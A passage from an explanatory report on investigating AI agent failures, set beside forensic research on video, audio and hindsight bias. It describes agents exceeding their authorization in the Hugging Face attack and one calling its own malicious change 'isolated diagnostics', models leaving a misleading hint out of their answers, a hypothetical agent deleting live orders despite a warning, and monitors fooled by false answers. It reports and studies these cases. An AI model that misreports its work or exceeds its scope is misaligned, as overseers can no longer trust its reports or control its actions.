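| CORRECT | 62.5% → 72.3% | 41.9% → 50.0% |

The average gain was 11.2 percentage points for the agent and 7.7 for the step. DuoTrace also beat filters that kept the same number of steps but selected them at random, from the start, or by words such as "error", so the choice of steps matters as well as the shorter length. Filtering also cut CORRECT's running time on the longer transcripts from 81.4 to 33.1 minutes.

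A filter can discard the step that caused a failure. In the 58 longer and more complex runs, the step that human annotators had blamed was among the filter's top 20% of steps in 91.4% of cases. In the remaining cases, about one in 12, the filter kept that step only if it was next to one in the top 20%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the filter may drop failures that resemble normal behaviour.

The origin of the shop's accident looks like that, since opening a configuration file is one of the most ordinary things an agent can do. The filter would select two of the eight steps, probably the warning in step 6 and the deletion in step 7. If each step leads only to the next, the filter would also keep steps 5 and 8 and drop the stale file in step 3. The diagnosing model would then receive a record with the same late start that makes the agent look reckless.

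### An index or a replacement

How much harm a missing step does depends on whether the reader can still get to it. A partial record is an index if it points to passages in a full record that the reader can open, and a replacement if it is all the reader has. The filtered transcript of the shop's run is an index while the company keeps the original, but it becomes a replacement if the company deletes the original to save storage.

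A summary that starts as an index to the transcripts can become a substitute for them once investigators lose access. While the Hugging Face investigators were at OpenAI's offices, they used their searches as an index. GPT-5.6 Sol explained each passage it flagged and rated its importance from 1 to 5, and a person could then open the transcript. The investigators later added an episode in which an agent had promised to run an experiment likely to ruin its own task. The analysis agent's account did not make clear whether the agent ran the experiment. The investigators had left the offices by then, so their report states only that the agent's reasoning suggests it would.

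Where the investigators had to paraphrase the agents' reasoning, readers of the public report must rely on the paraphrase. The investigators put angle brackets around any part whose original meaning they were unsure of, which preserves some of the uncertainty that an unmarked paraphrase would hide.

An index lets a reader catch inventions and borrowed viewpoints by checking the original. It helps less with omissions, because people rarely open passages that the index doesn't list. Wijk and colleagues also read some randomly selected passages, which gives an investigator a chance of finding what the search missed.

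### What written reasoning proves

An agent's chain of thought can settle questions that its actions leave open. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An investigator who saw only the agent's commands might have thought it had misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

An agent's answers or final messages may not mention what its reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained models for others to run, 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. One hint was a professor's opinion, for example, and another an answer that supposedly came from a stolen answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the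 hint:

| Where the hint appears | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of all these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, so someone who read only the answers would miss it. The answer left out the hint in 63% of the 9,222 cases in which the reasoning mentioned it. The share of cases with the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

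In the models with the highest omission rates, most omissions occurred when the model reasoned at length and then answered with a single letter. An answer of "C" leaves out all of the reasoning, so it is weak evidence of an attempt to hide the hint. Other cases look more like concealment. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option, but its answer defended a different option, the hinted one, with a biological explanation that did not appear in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its reasoning that it would leave out a particular statement to avoid confusion.

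The exact percentages depend on a keyword search, which is a crude method. Young notes that it misses paraphrases. It can also count words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent" when they have nothing to do with the hint, which is more likely in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. A model that chose the hinted answer might also have made the same mistake without the hint, so some of the 11.8% of cases with no mention of it anywhere may be ordinary errors, not hidden influence.

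Even the raw reasoning can give a false picture of how a model reached its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared what nine open-weight models wrote with the models' internal activity. After each reasoning step, the researchers used that activity to estimate the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They treated the model as committed to that answer once the probability passed 30%, and checked whether the written reasoning had reached it yet.

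The model's written reasoning matched its internal signal at only 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches that the researchers classified, 58.0% came after the internal signal had settled, while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. Much of this later text seems to have had no effect on the result. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced it, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Three AI judges that were given only the written reasoning largely agreed with one another, but they put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category from the one the internal signals indicated.

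In the shop's run, the agent's remark about replicas in step 6 may not be why it went ahead, although it appears to explain the decision. The agent may already have decided on the deletion when it connected to db-04. If so, rewording the warning might not prevent a repeat.

Li and colleagues used a proxy to measure when an answer formed, and they did not measure why it formed. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they solved problems with known answers instead of operating tools. Results varied widely by task, from 4.4% agreement for one model on a set of planning puzzles to more than 91% for others on logic and general-knowledge questions. The study shows that we can't assume written reasoning follows the order in which a decision formed, but it doesn't show how often a mismatch misleads people investigating an agent.

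An agent's writing is better evidence of what it considered than of what it didn't. If it writes that an action is out of scope, then scope came up during the run, even if other factors drove the decision. But a hint or warning it never mentions may still have affected what it did.

These experiments used raw reasoning. Young left out proprietary models such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini partly because their developers process the reasoning to varying degrees before showing it. Investigators who receive a summary of the reasoning have to allow for errors in both. If a developer withholds the reasoning, investigators lose the admissions along with the misleading explanations. In the Hugging Face case that would have been a net loss, because the admissions were the clearest evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions.

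### Agents' reports on their own work

Users often learn what an agent did from its closing message, and they may have no reason to look further if the agent reports success. But the agent may have left out an obstacle it met, and the failure may have begun there. Suppose the shop's configuration file had been missing and the agent had taken the address from an old note instead. The message "The test database is empty and ready" would give the engineer no hint that anything had gone wrong before the deletion, and an investigator who started from it would have no reason to look for the missing file.

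A misleading report can come from a mistake, an omission or deception, and the report alone may not show which. The shop's agent repeated an error from a file it had read. The agent that described its attack on Hugging Face as "isolated diagnostics" had written the malicious change itself. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the file from the first and the submitted code from the second.

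## What forensic audio and video research shows about altered records

A video or sound recording can keep every moment of an event and still lead people to different conclusions, depending on how fast it plays, where the camera was, and what someone has told them to listen for. Psychologists have tested all three effects, mostly with footage of crimes, police work and sport. None of the experiments described here used an AI system's log, so their findings apply to logs only as far as logs resemble recordings. Video was part of the evidence in one well-known AI failure, the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, and investigators could check it against the car's own data.

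### Slow motion and intent

In 2007 John Lewis shot and killed a police officer during a robbery at a doughnut shop in Philadelphia. Jurors watched the surveillance footage at normal speed and repeatedly in slow motion, then convicted him. His lawyer argued on appeal that slow motion had made a reflex look like a decision, but the court rejected the argument.

Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, tested the lawyer's idea in four experiments with 1,610 people, using real surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. In one experiment, some people watched a shooting at normal speed and others watched it 2.25 times slower, according to Business Insider's *Study*. Those who saw the slow version were more likely to think the gunman had acted intentionally. Similarly, people who watched a banned helmet-to-helmet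 tackle in slow motion thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet, according to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*.

The researchers also used viewers' answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016) reports that 39 of these juries would have begun deliberations unanimously in favour of convicting with the normal-speed video, and 150 with the slow version. Much of this nearly fourfold difference comes from the requirement of unanimity. If each juror independently votes to convict with probability *p*, all 12 do so with probability *p*¹², so 39 in 1,000 corresponds to a *p* of about 76%, and 150 in 1,000 to about 85%. A gap of nine percentage points between individuals is enough to produce the fourfold gap between juries. Unlike real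 jurors, the simulated ones also never talked to one another.

Part of the explanation is that slow-motion viewers felt the gunman had more time to think. Telling them how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. Showing people both speeds also reduced the bias without removing it in four further experiments with 2,737 people, which Bownds (2016) lists from the paper's abstract in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that people who saw both speeds were just under twice as likely as normal-speed viewers to vote for first-degree murder, a ratio that probably refers to the simulated juries. Lewis's jurors had also seen both speeds.

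Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2022), in *Slow motion bias*, tried a simpler correction, a stamp on the screen giving the playback speed. They showed 102 people four basketball fouls, each at normal, half and quarter speed, and 56 of the viewers saw the stamp. Everyone rated how intentional each foul was on a scale from 0 to 10.

Fouls looked more intentional at quarter speed than at normal speed, with or without the stamp, which lowered the ratings by about the same amount at every speed. The gap between quarter and normal speed was small (Cohen's *d* = 0.28, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). Half speed made no reliable difference. The researchers had planned to analyse only 40 people, and in that smaller group the stamp had no clear effect.

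Viewers can't easily correct for altered playback speed themselves either. Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues found in *Time and video speed perception* (2025) that people misjudge both the speed of an altered clip and the length of the original event. Anyone who receives slowed footage, as journalists did after the Cruise crash, may therefore have little idea how quickly the events happened.

These experiments show that playback speed changes judgments of intent, but not which speed makes those judgments more accurate. Hüttner and colleagues point out that nobody has an objective measure of what a player intended, so normal speed might hide intent as easily as slow motion exaggerates it. Slow motion also helped their viewers notice that a foul had occurred. Slow motion does not always make violence look worse. *Slow motion in films and video clips*, citing an analysis of the video of Los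 Angeles police beating the motorist Rodney King, reports that the slowed footage made the violence look less harmful and King look more active.

### Professional referees

Most of these viewers had no special training. Football referees judge fouls for a living, and two studies have tested whether slow motion sways them too:

| | Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* | Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* |
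|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 elite referees from five European countries | 80 elite English referees and assistant referees |
| Material | 60 tackles from international matches | 60 incidents from foreign leagues |
| Slow version | Quarter speed, same action, four times as long | Quarter speed, same length, less of the action |
| Viewings before each decision | One | Two |
| Agreement with an expert panel, real time → slow motion | 61% → 63% | 55.0% → 55.4% |
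| Effect of slow motion on sanctions | Harsher overall | Milder for yellow-card incidents, harsher for red-card incidents |

Spitz and colleagues asked referees to choose no card, a yellow card (a caution) or a red card (a sending-off). Slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher choice by about 2.5. In their statistical model, a typical referee has about a 6% chance of wrongly giving a red card for a typical yellow-card tackle when watching in real time, and about 13% in slow motion. For a tackle that deserves a red card, the chance of giving one rises from about 41% to 63%. Slow motion therefore increases errors on yellow-card tackles and reduces them on red-card tackles, which helps explain how sanctions could become harsher while accuracy hardly changed.

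Mather and Breivik also asked officials directly whether each act was deliberate. Those who saw only slow motion said yes 53.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for real time, a difference that could easily be chance. Officials did distinguish more sharply between moderate and serious offences in slow motion. When they saw both speeds, the order did not significantly affect their judgments of intent or the sanction they chose, but contact looked heavier to them when the slow clip came first.

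In both studies, slow motion made red-card incidents look worse. The results differed for yellow-card incidents, possibly because the clips differed. Spitz and colleagues kept the action the same, so their referees had four times as long to view it in slow motion. Mather and Breivik kept every clip at six seconds, so their real-time versions showed more of the build-up and aftermath. Neither study changed speed alone. Another difference is that Spitz and colleagues measured sanctions, which depend on danger and force as well as intent.

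The 2019/20 guidance from football's rule-making body recommended slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for the intensity of an offence. Mather and Breivik think this restriction could be relaxed, while Spitz and colleagues recommend using only real-time footage to judge intent and danger. Slow motion did not significantly improve agreement with the experts in either study, so referees appear to lose little by judging intensity at normal speed.

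### The camera's point of view

Police body cameras film from the officer's chest or shoulder, so the officer is often out of the picture. A dashboard camera films the officer from outside. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, ran eight experiments to compare the two views. People rated from 1 to 7 how intentional an action was. These are some of the results:

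| What people watched | Participants | Body camera | Dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real police incidents | 250 | 5.10 | 5.61 |
| One man bumping into another (staged) | 105 | 2.66 | 3.25 |
| One woman bumping into another (staged) | 220 | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| Everyday acts such as tipping over a cup, with the wearer's body out of view | 308 | 4.97 | 6.40 |
| A police incident, after reading the officer's report | 203 | 3.09 | 3.63 |

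The staged bumps give the cleanest comparison because the cameras filmed the same moment, differing only in viewpoint. Across all eight experiments, the average correlation between viewpoint and judged intent was 0.30.

Turner and colleagues found no support for the idea that the effect occurs because people who see through an officer's eyes sympathize with the officer. Asking people to take the officer's perspective did not change the effect, and neither did telling them that the officer had hurt an innocent person. How much of the officer they could see did matter. When the body camera showed the wearer's arms or feet, the rating for everyday acts rose to 6.46, about the same as for the dashboard camera. Adding the wearer's name and photograph made almost no difference.

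The last experiment used jury-eligible people in Illinois. They judged an incident in which an officer knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who accelerated and crashed. Those who read only the police report gave the lowest rating for intent, 2.10. Yet 73% of them wanted to indict the officer for assault, compared with 71% of those who also saw the dashboard video and 49% of those who also saw the body-camera video. Turner and colleagues had expected higher intent ratings to go with more indictments and can't fully explain why this didn't happen. Ratings of intent therefore seem to be an unreliable guide to people's verdicts.

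The effect may also depend on the incident and the question. In *Everybody has an Angle* (Korva, 2022), 330 people watched a simulated police use of force from a body camera, a security camera or a bystander's camera. The angle had no general effect on their judgments, but their existing attitudes to the police did. Korva asked questions such as whether the force was justified and did not use a dashboard camera, so the result does not directly contradict Turner's, but it suggests that viewpoint matters less when viewers already have strong opinions.

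### Words that a transcript suggests

Police in Australia sometimes record suspects secretly, and the sound is often so poor that jurors receive a police transcript to help them follow it. Fraser (2017), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, tested how such a transcript affects listeners, using one minute of audio from a murder trial. A detective had transcribed one passage as "at the start we made a pact", and the phrase was crucial to the conviction. Fraser had found in earlier research that the transcription was inaccurate.

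The experiment had three stages:

1. All 76 participants listened without any suggestion, as often as they liked, and wrote down what they heard.
2. Fraser's software randomly gave each person one phrase to listen for. It was either the detective's phrase or "Adelaide bank account", which Fraser had made up because it vaguely matched some syllables in another part of the recording.
3. Participants could then try the transcription again. Most did.

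| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the phrase before any suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Heard it in the expected place, definitely or probably, after the suggestion | 37 of 37 | 11 of 39 |
| Wrote it on the second attempt, after the suggestion | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |
| Wrote it on the second attempt, after the other suggestion | 4 of 31 | 0 of 30 |

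The bottom row helps separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of listening again. Four people heard the invented phrase after only listening again, far fewer than the 24 who had received it as a suggestion.

The suggestions did not work equally well. Most people could not hear the detective's phrase even when they tried. "Adelaide bank account" fits the sounds better than that phrase does, and a quarter of the participants had already heard "bank account" without prompting. Fraser therefore rejects the idea that a transcript can make people hear whatever it says. She also warns against treating agreement as proof, because all 37 people heard the made-up phrase, yet nobody knows what the speaker said at that point.

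An early interpretation can also affect how people hear the rest of a recording. Before any suggestion, 3% of participants wrote "bank" for the first 15 seconds of the audio. That rose to 37% after they heard about the Adelaide bank account, which they located in the next 15 seconds. The detective seems to have made a similar mistake when, having heard a "pact", he transcribed part of the later passage as another reference to it.

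Fraser reports, citing earlier work with Stevenson and Marks, that a suggested interpretation of a disputed crisis call persisted. The 2017 experiment did not measure persistence directly, because no one tried to correct the suggestion. It also used a single recording, and the volunteers, recruited mostly through email lists and the author's contacts, knew almost nothing about the case. Fraser argues that real jurors are in a worse position because they never hear the tape without knowing what the police think is on it.

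### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated system was driving, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the videos made it clear the collision would have been hard for a human or an automated driver to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. The forward-facing dashboard video gives that impression. Herzberg's shoes appear first, about two seconds before the impact, in what looks like near-total darkness.

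Phoenix New Times pointed out that Uber's video of the collision made the location look much darker than it is. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that examines serious transport accidents, visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the video, according to the agency's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Five of the six nearby street lights were working when police arrived.

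Tempe police also re-enacted the crash four days later, with an officer standing in the road with a bicycle. A second officer, driving the car from the crash, could see the officer with the bicycle from at least 638 feet away, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. This test probably overstates how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, because the officer driving was going slowly and knew where to look.

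A second forward camera, part of the automated system, also showed Herzberg only about two seconds before impact. This match doesn't confirm that nobody could have seen her sooner, though someone comparing the two videos might have thought it did. Two cameras can produce similar footage because both perform poorly at night, and neither of these recorded what a human eye would have seen.

The car's sensor data told a different story:

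| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detected an unknown object, which the system assumed was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It saw an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
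| 1.2 | It recognized an emergency, and a programmed one-second delay on braking began |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, and by then hard braking could no longer prevent one.

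A stopping-distance calculation shows how much the choice of evidence matters. A car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. The car was going about 44 mph, or 65 feet per second. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would have needed about 170 feet to stop.

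The car was only about 125 feet from Herzberg when she appeared on the video. A driver who saw no better than the camera probably could not have stopped in time, although braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Radar had detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. Moir's conclusion was therefore reasonable on the assumption that the video showed what a driver could have seen, but that assumption was wrong.

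A camera inside the car filmed the operator looking down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before. She told the NTSB that she had been using a tablet that displayed the route and let her flag unusual events, but the tablet's data showed that she had not interacted with it in the last 19 minutes. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that Tempe police reached the same conclusion.

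The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that anyone would lose concentration after driving the same route so many times without incident, and that the NTSB should not have put the operator first among the causes. Better data established when the system detected Herzberg and what the operator was doing, but people who accept those facts can still disagree about who deserves most of the blame.

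### Logs without times

The Uber case is about brightness, which has no obvious equivalent in a text log. The comparison with slow motion looks more promising. If an investigator received the car's data without timestamps, the entries would show the system detecting something, repeatedly reclassifying it, planning to steer around it, identifying an emergency, withholding braking and only then sounding an alert. This could read like a long series of ignored chances, although the whole sequence took 5.4 seconds.

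For a log without times to mislead people in the way that slow motion does, three things have to be true:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Readers who see no times infer how long an event lasted from the length or detail of the log | Conjecture: the video experiments did not test it |
| People who think an actor had more time see more intent | Good support for video and human actors |
| An actor with more time had more opportunity to think | Plausible for humans, doubtful for AI agents |

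In the experiment by Hüttner and colleagues, people who felt that a player had more time also rated the foul as more intentional (a correlation of 0.57). This is imperfect evidence for the middle premise because they gave both ratings together, so one answer may have influenced the other. Their estimates of the duration in seconds showed no such relationship with intent.

The comparison is weakest at its last premise. A language model can write a paragraph of reasoning in a couple of seconds, or sit idle for ten minutes waiting for a slow tool. If the online shop's log showed two seconds between the warning and the deletion, that wouldn't establish that the agent had no chance to consider the warning, though a reader used to human reaction times might conclude so. Nor would a long log establish that the agent deliberated at length. What the agent read and wrote between the two steps is better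 evidence, though its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the decision.

If the slow-motion bias carries over to logs, timestamps might not remove it, since viewers who knew a video's real speed or duration still saw more intent in slow motion. Investigators still need timestamps to work out the order of events across several systems and whether a person could have stepped in. Without the car's timings, nobody could have calculated that it had room to stop. When times are missing, investigators may have to estimate, as happened with some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

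The findings about camera viewpoint are harder to apply to AI agents' transcripts. A transcript resembles dashboard footage in that the agent appears in nearly every line, while the people who set its permissions or maintained its files do not. If visible actors seem to act more intentionally in text, as they do in video, readers would overestimate the agent's part in a failure. But a transcript also contains the agent's reasoning, which makes it partly like a first-person view, so the comparison gives no clear prediction.

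### Labels on ambiguous lines

Before deleting the orders, the shop's agent wrote that replicas are normal on a shared test server. That comment could be a reasonable judgment or an excuse for ignoring a warning. If an analysis agent labels it "dismissed safety warning" and an investigator reads the label first, the investigator may think the comment confirms the label, much as a listener given a suggested transcript may hear those words in a recording. The investigator may then read the surrounding steps the same way.

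Both situations involve ambiguous evidence, a suggestion from someone who seems to know more, and a person who believes they are checking the original for themselves. Fraser's participants could replay the audio as often as they wanted, and many still heard the suggested words. Access to the original log line may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems if the reader sees the label first.

Fraser's listeners were unsure which words the speaker had used, whereas the words in a log are usually clear and the doubt is about what they mean. Her experiment shows that a suggestion can change what people perceive, but it did not test whether a suggestion changes how they interpret a clear sentence. One of her two phrases was more successful than the other, which suggests that a label would be most dangerous when it is wrong but plausible, and that an absurd one might have little effect.

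Some evidence suggests that people judge a written version of an event differently from a video of it. UIC's *Jurors respond negatively to police overreactions to Black Americans* describes a study in which more than 250 mock jurors learned about the same arrest from body-camera footage, a transcript of the footage, or a plain account of the facts. Those who saw the video were less likely to find the arrested person guilty of resisting and rated the officer's use of force as less justifiable. The transcript included every statement and action, but it could not convey the officer's anger as the video did. An AI agent has no face or tone of voice for a log to omit, so the study supports the general point that a record's form can affect judgments, but it doesn't show that logs mislead people about AI.

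An experiment on logs could follow Fraser's design. Some readers would interpret an ambiguous transcript before seeing any label, and others would first see an accusing, excusing or neutral label. Researchers could vary the timestamps separately. They could use failures with a planted cause, like those in Zhu and Pu's benchmark, to tell whether a label made readers less accurate or only changed their interpretation. AI models that analyse transcripts need a separate test, but the same materials would work.

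## How knowing the outcome changes the reading of a record

A label such as "dismissed safety warning" influences how a reader interprets a line. Knowing how the run ended has a stronger influence, and investigators nearly always know this before they start reading. Anyone who opens the online shop's transcript, for example, already knows that the live orders are gone.

Knowing the outcome can lead to two different mistakes. Two shops could have identical records up to the deletion. In both, a file labels db-04 "test", the database returns the same warning about replicas, and the agent deletes the orders without asking. At the first shop, db-04 holds live orders. At the second, it is a test server, and nobody reviews the run.

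Hindsight bias distorts a reader's estimate of how probable an outcome was. A reader shows it by deciding that the first agent could easily have recognized a live server, if they would have thought a live server unlikely had the record stopped at step 6. Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. A reader who calls the first agent reckless and the second one efficient shows this bias, because both agents had the same information and made the same choice. A reader can avoid hindsight bias and still show outcome bias by accepting that nobody could have foreseen the loss but marking the agent down for it anyway.

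### Experiments with people

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. People who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than the uninformed group had. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but being told an ending still raised their estimates of it. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and others repeated that second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found the same effect.

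In one case from Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's 1988 study of outcome bias, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision as better when the patient recovered than when he died, although they had the same information about the risks in both versions. Most of the students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. A 2023 replication by Feldman's group with 692 people found a much larger effect than the original (a standardized difference of 0.77 instead of 0.21). The study design may explain some of the difference, because the original participants saw both versions of a case and could notice that only the ending had changed.

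The form of the evidence also affects hindsight bias. In 2006 Neal Roese and colleagues showed people traffic accidents either as computer animations or as text with diagrams, and the bias was considerably larger with the animations. But when an animation stopped shortly before the collision, people who hadn't seen the ending could rate a crash as more likely than people who had. A vivid record of events heading towards disaster can apparently make the disaster seem more likely whether or not people know the outcome.

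### How a partial record might make hindsight worse

These experiments gave everyone the same account and varied what they knew about the ending. In a real investigation, knowing the ending can also change the account. Someone who writes the incident report knowing that the shop lost its orders keeps the lines that lead to the deletion and leaves out the options the agent rejected and the checks that went well. This makes the failure look more foreseeable than it would in the full transcript.

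The evidence for this chain is uneven. The first link occurred in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI chose the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. Rejected options plausibly disappear, since a command log contains only what an agent did, but nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in incident reports. The last link has only indirect support. In Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's experiment, people who read one side of a dispute were more confident than people who read both, and in Roese's, smooth animations produced more hindsight bias than diagrams did. Neither study shortened a record after the fact and measured the effect on hindsight. Obvious gaps might even make some readers more cautious.

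Sidney Dekker, who writes about human error in aviation and other dangerous work, offers an influential way to counter hindsight in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. He advises investigators to reconstruct the situation as it looked from the inside while it unfolded, and to work out why people's actions made sense to them. He also distinguishes data that were physically available from data that someone in that position could have observed. In the shop's case, an investigator would read the file and the warning in the order the agent encountered them.

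An investigator can reconstruct the situation as it appeared to the agent only if the record includes what the agent read. If the record contains only outputs, the outcome is the most informative evidence left.

### When the outcome is legitimate evidence

Outcomes are still useful evidence. A failed run tells an investigator something about the system that produced it, and the correct answer to a task helps to show where the work went wrong. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the tasks' correct answers or test results, it found the decisive step in 30.3% of the TraceElephant runs, up from 26.1%, and the responsible component in 65.9%, up from 59.1%. The other four diagnostic methods they tried also improved on average. Every run in the collection had failed, so the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing what success would have looked like, which is a little different from knowing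 that a run failed.

A small calculation separates a legitimate use of the outcome from a biased one. Suppose that the shop's agent is careless in 20% of its jobs, meaning that it skips a check it ought to make. Careless jobs destroy the wrong data 5% of the time, and careful ones 1% of the time. Before reading anything, an investigator who hears that the wrong data are gone should calculate the probability that the agent was careless as

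(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.010 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 56%.

The bad outcome has nearly tripled the probability, and quite properly. An investigator who jumps to 90% has gone further than the evidence allows.

If an investigator has a complete transcript showing exactly which checks the agent made, the outcome adds no evidence about whether the agent was careless. Two agents that made the same checks were equally careful, even if only one lost the data, and judging that one more harshly would be outcome bias. When the record is partial, the outcome can be evidence about checks the record doesn't show. The investigator then has good reason to rely more on the outcome, but less evidence to check the resulting judgment against. This is probably the best reason to worry about hindsight and missing records together, and it doesn't depend on any of the untested links above.

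The shop also learns from the failure that its labels go stale. It should act on that, but it can't fairly judge earlier decisions by what it learned later. Suppose that, on the morning of the deletion, 2% of the shop's "test" labels pointed to live servers, and that warnings about replicas were three times as common on live servers as on test servers. The odds that db-04 was live were then 2 to 98 before the warning and 6 to 98 after it. That is a probability of about 5.8%, so it would not have been obvious to the agent that the server was live.

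The agent may still have been at fault. Asking the engineer would have taken a few minutes, and a 5.8% chance of destroying every live order is far too high to accept to save that time. A reviewer who corrects for hindsight would criticize the agent for not asking rather than for not knowing, which is fairer but no less serious.

### AI models that know the answer

AI models now do much of the reading in investigations, and researchers have begun to test whether knowing the outcome also distorts the models' judgment. The test closest to Fischhoff's experiments is in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Models read 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences, and estimated how likely each consequence was. In separate sessions, Jhang told the models what had happened and asked them to ignore it and predict from the situation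 alone.

People who received a similar instruction from Fischhoff still overestimated, but the four model setups in Jhang's main hindsight test gave lower estimates than they did in real foresight. Without the instruction, estimates were 3.93 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting. Both shifts were smaller than the five points Jhang had chosen in advance as large enough to matter.

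That is mildly reassuring, but the situations were brief and came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. However, Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites a 2024 study of legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. Deciding who was responsible for a bad event is closer to investigating an incident than predicting everyday consequences is, so Jhang's result is a weak basis for trusting a model to investigate incidents.

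### Checking the conclusion instead of the reasoning

A model that has the right answer can look like a better investigator than it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight models acted as monitors, checking 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions for errors in the reasoning. Physicists, other AI models and the lead author had identified the first error, if any, in each solution. The monitors checked the solutions first without the correct answer, then with it and a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

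The monitors' balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when they had the correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where their catch rate rose by about 30 percentage points. For solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the catch rate fell by about eight points, but there were only 24 of these, so the drop could be chance. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8%.

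The most worrying result came when Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the monitors wrong solutions and told them that each solution's final answer was correct. The share of solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without being given an answer. The monitors passed 98 of those 177 solutions as sound when given the false answer, but only two when given the true one.

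The reverse also happened when the researchers gave the monitors a false answer that contradicted a sound solution. Flagging rose by 58 points, and 82.9% of the new flags named a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. An incident report written this way would look thorough because it would cite a numbered step and explain its supposed error.

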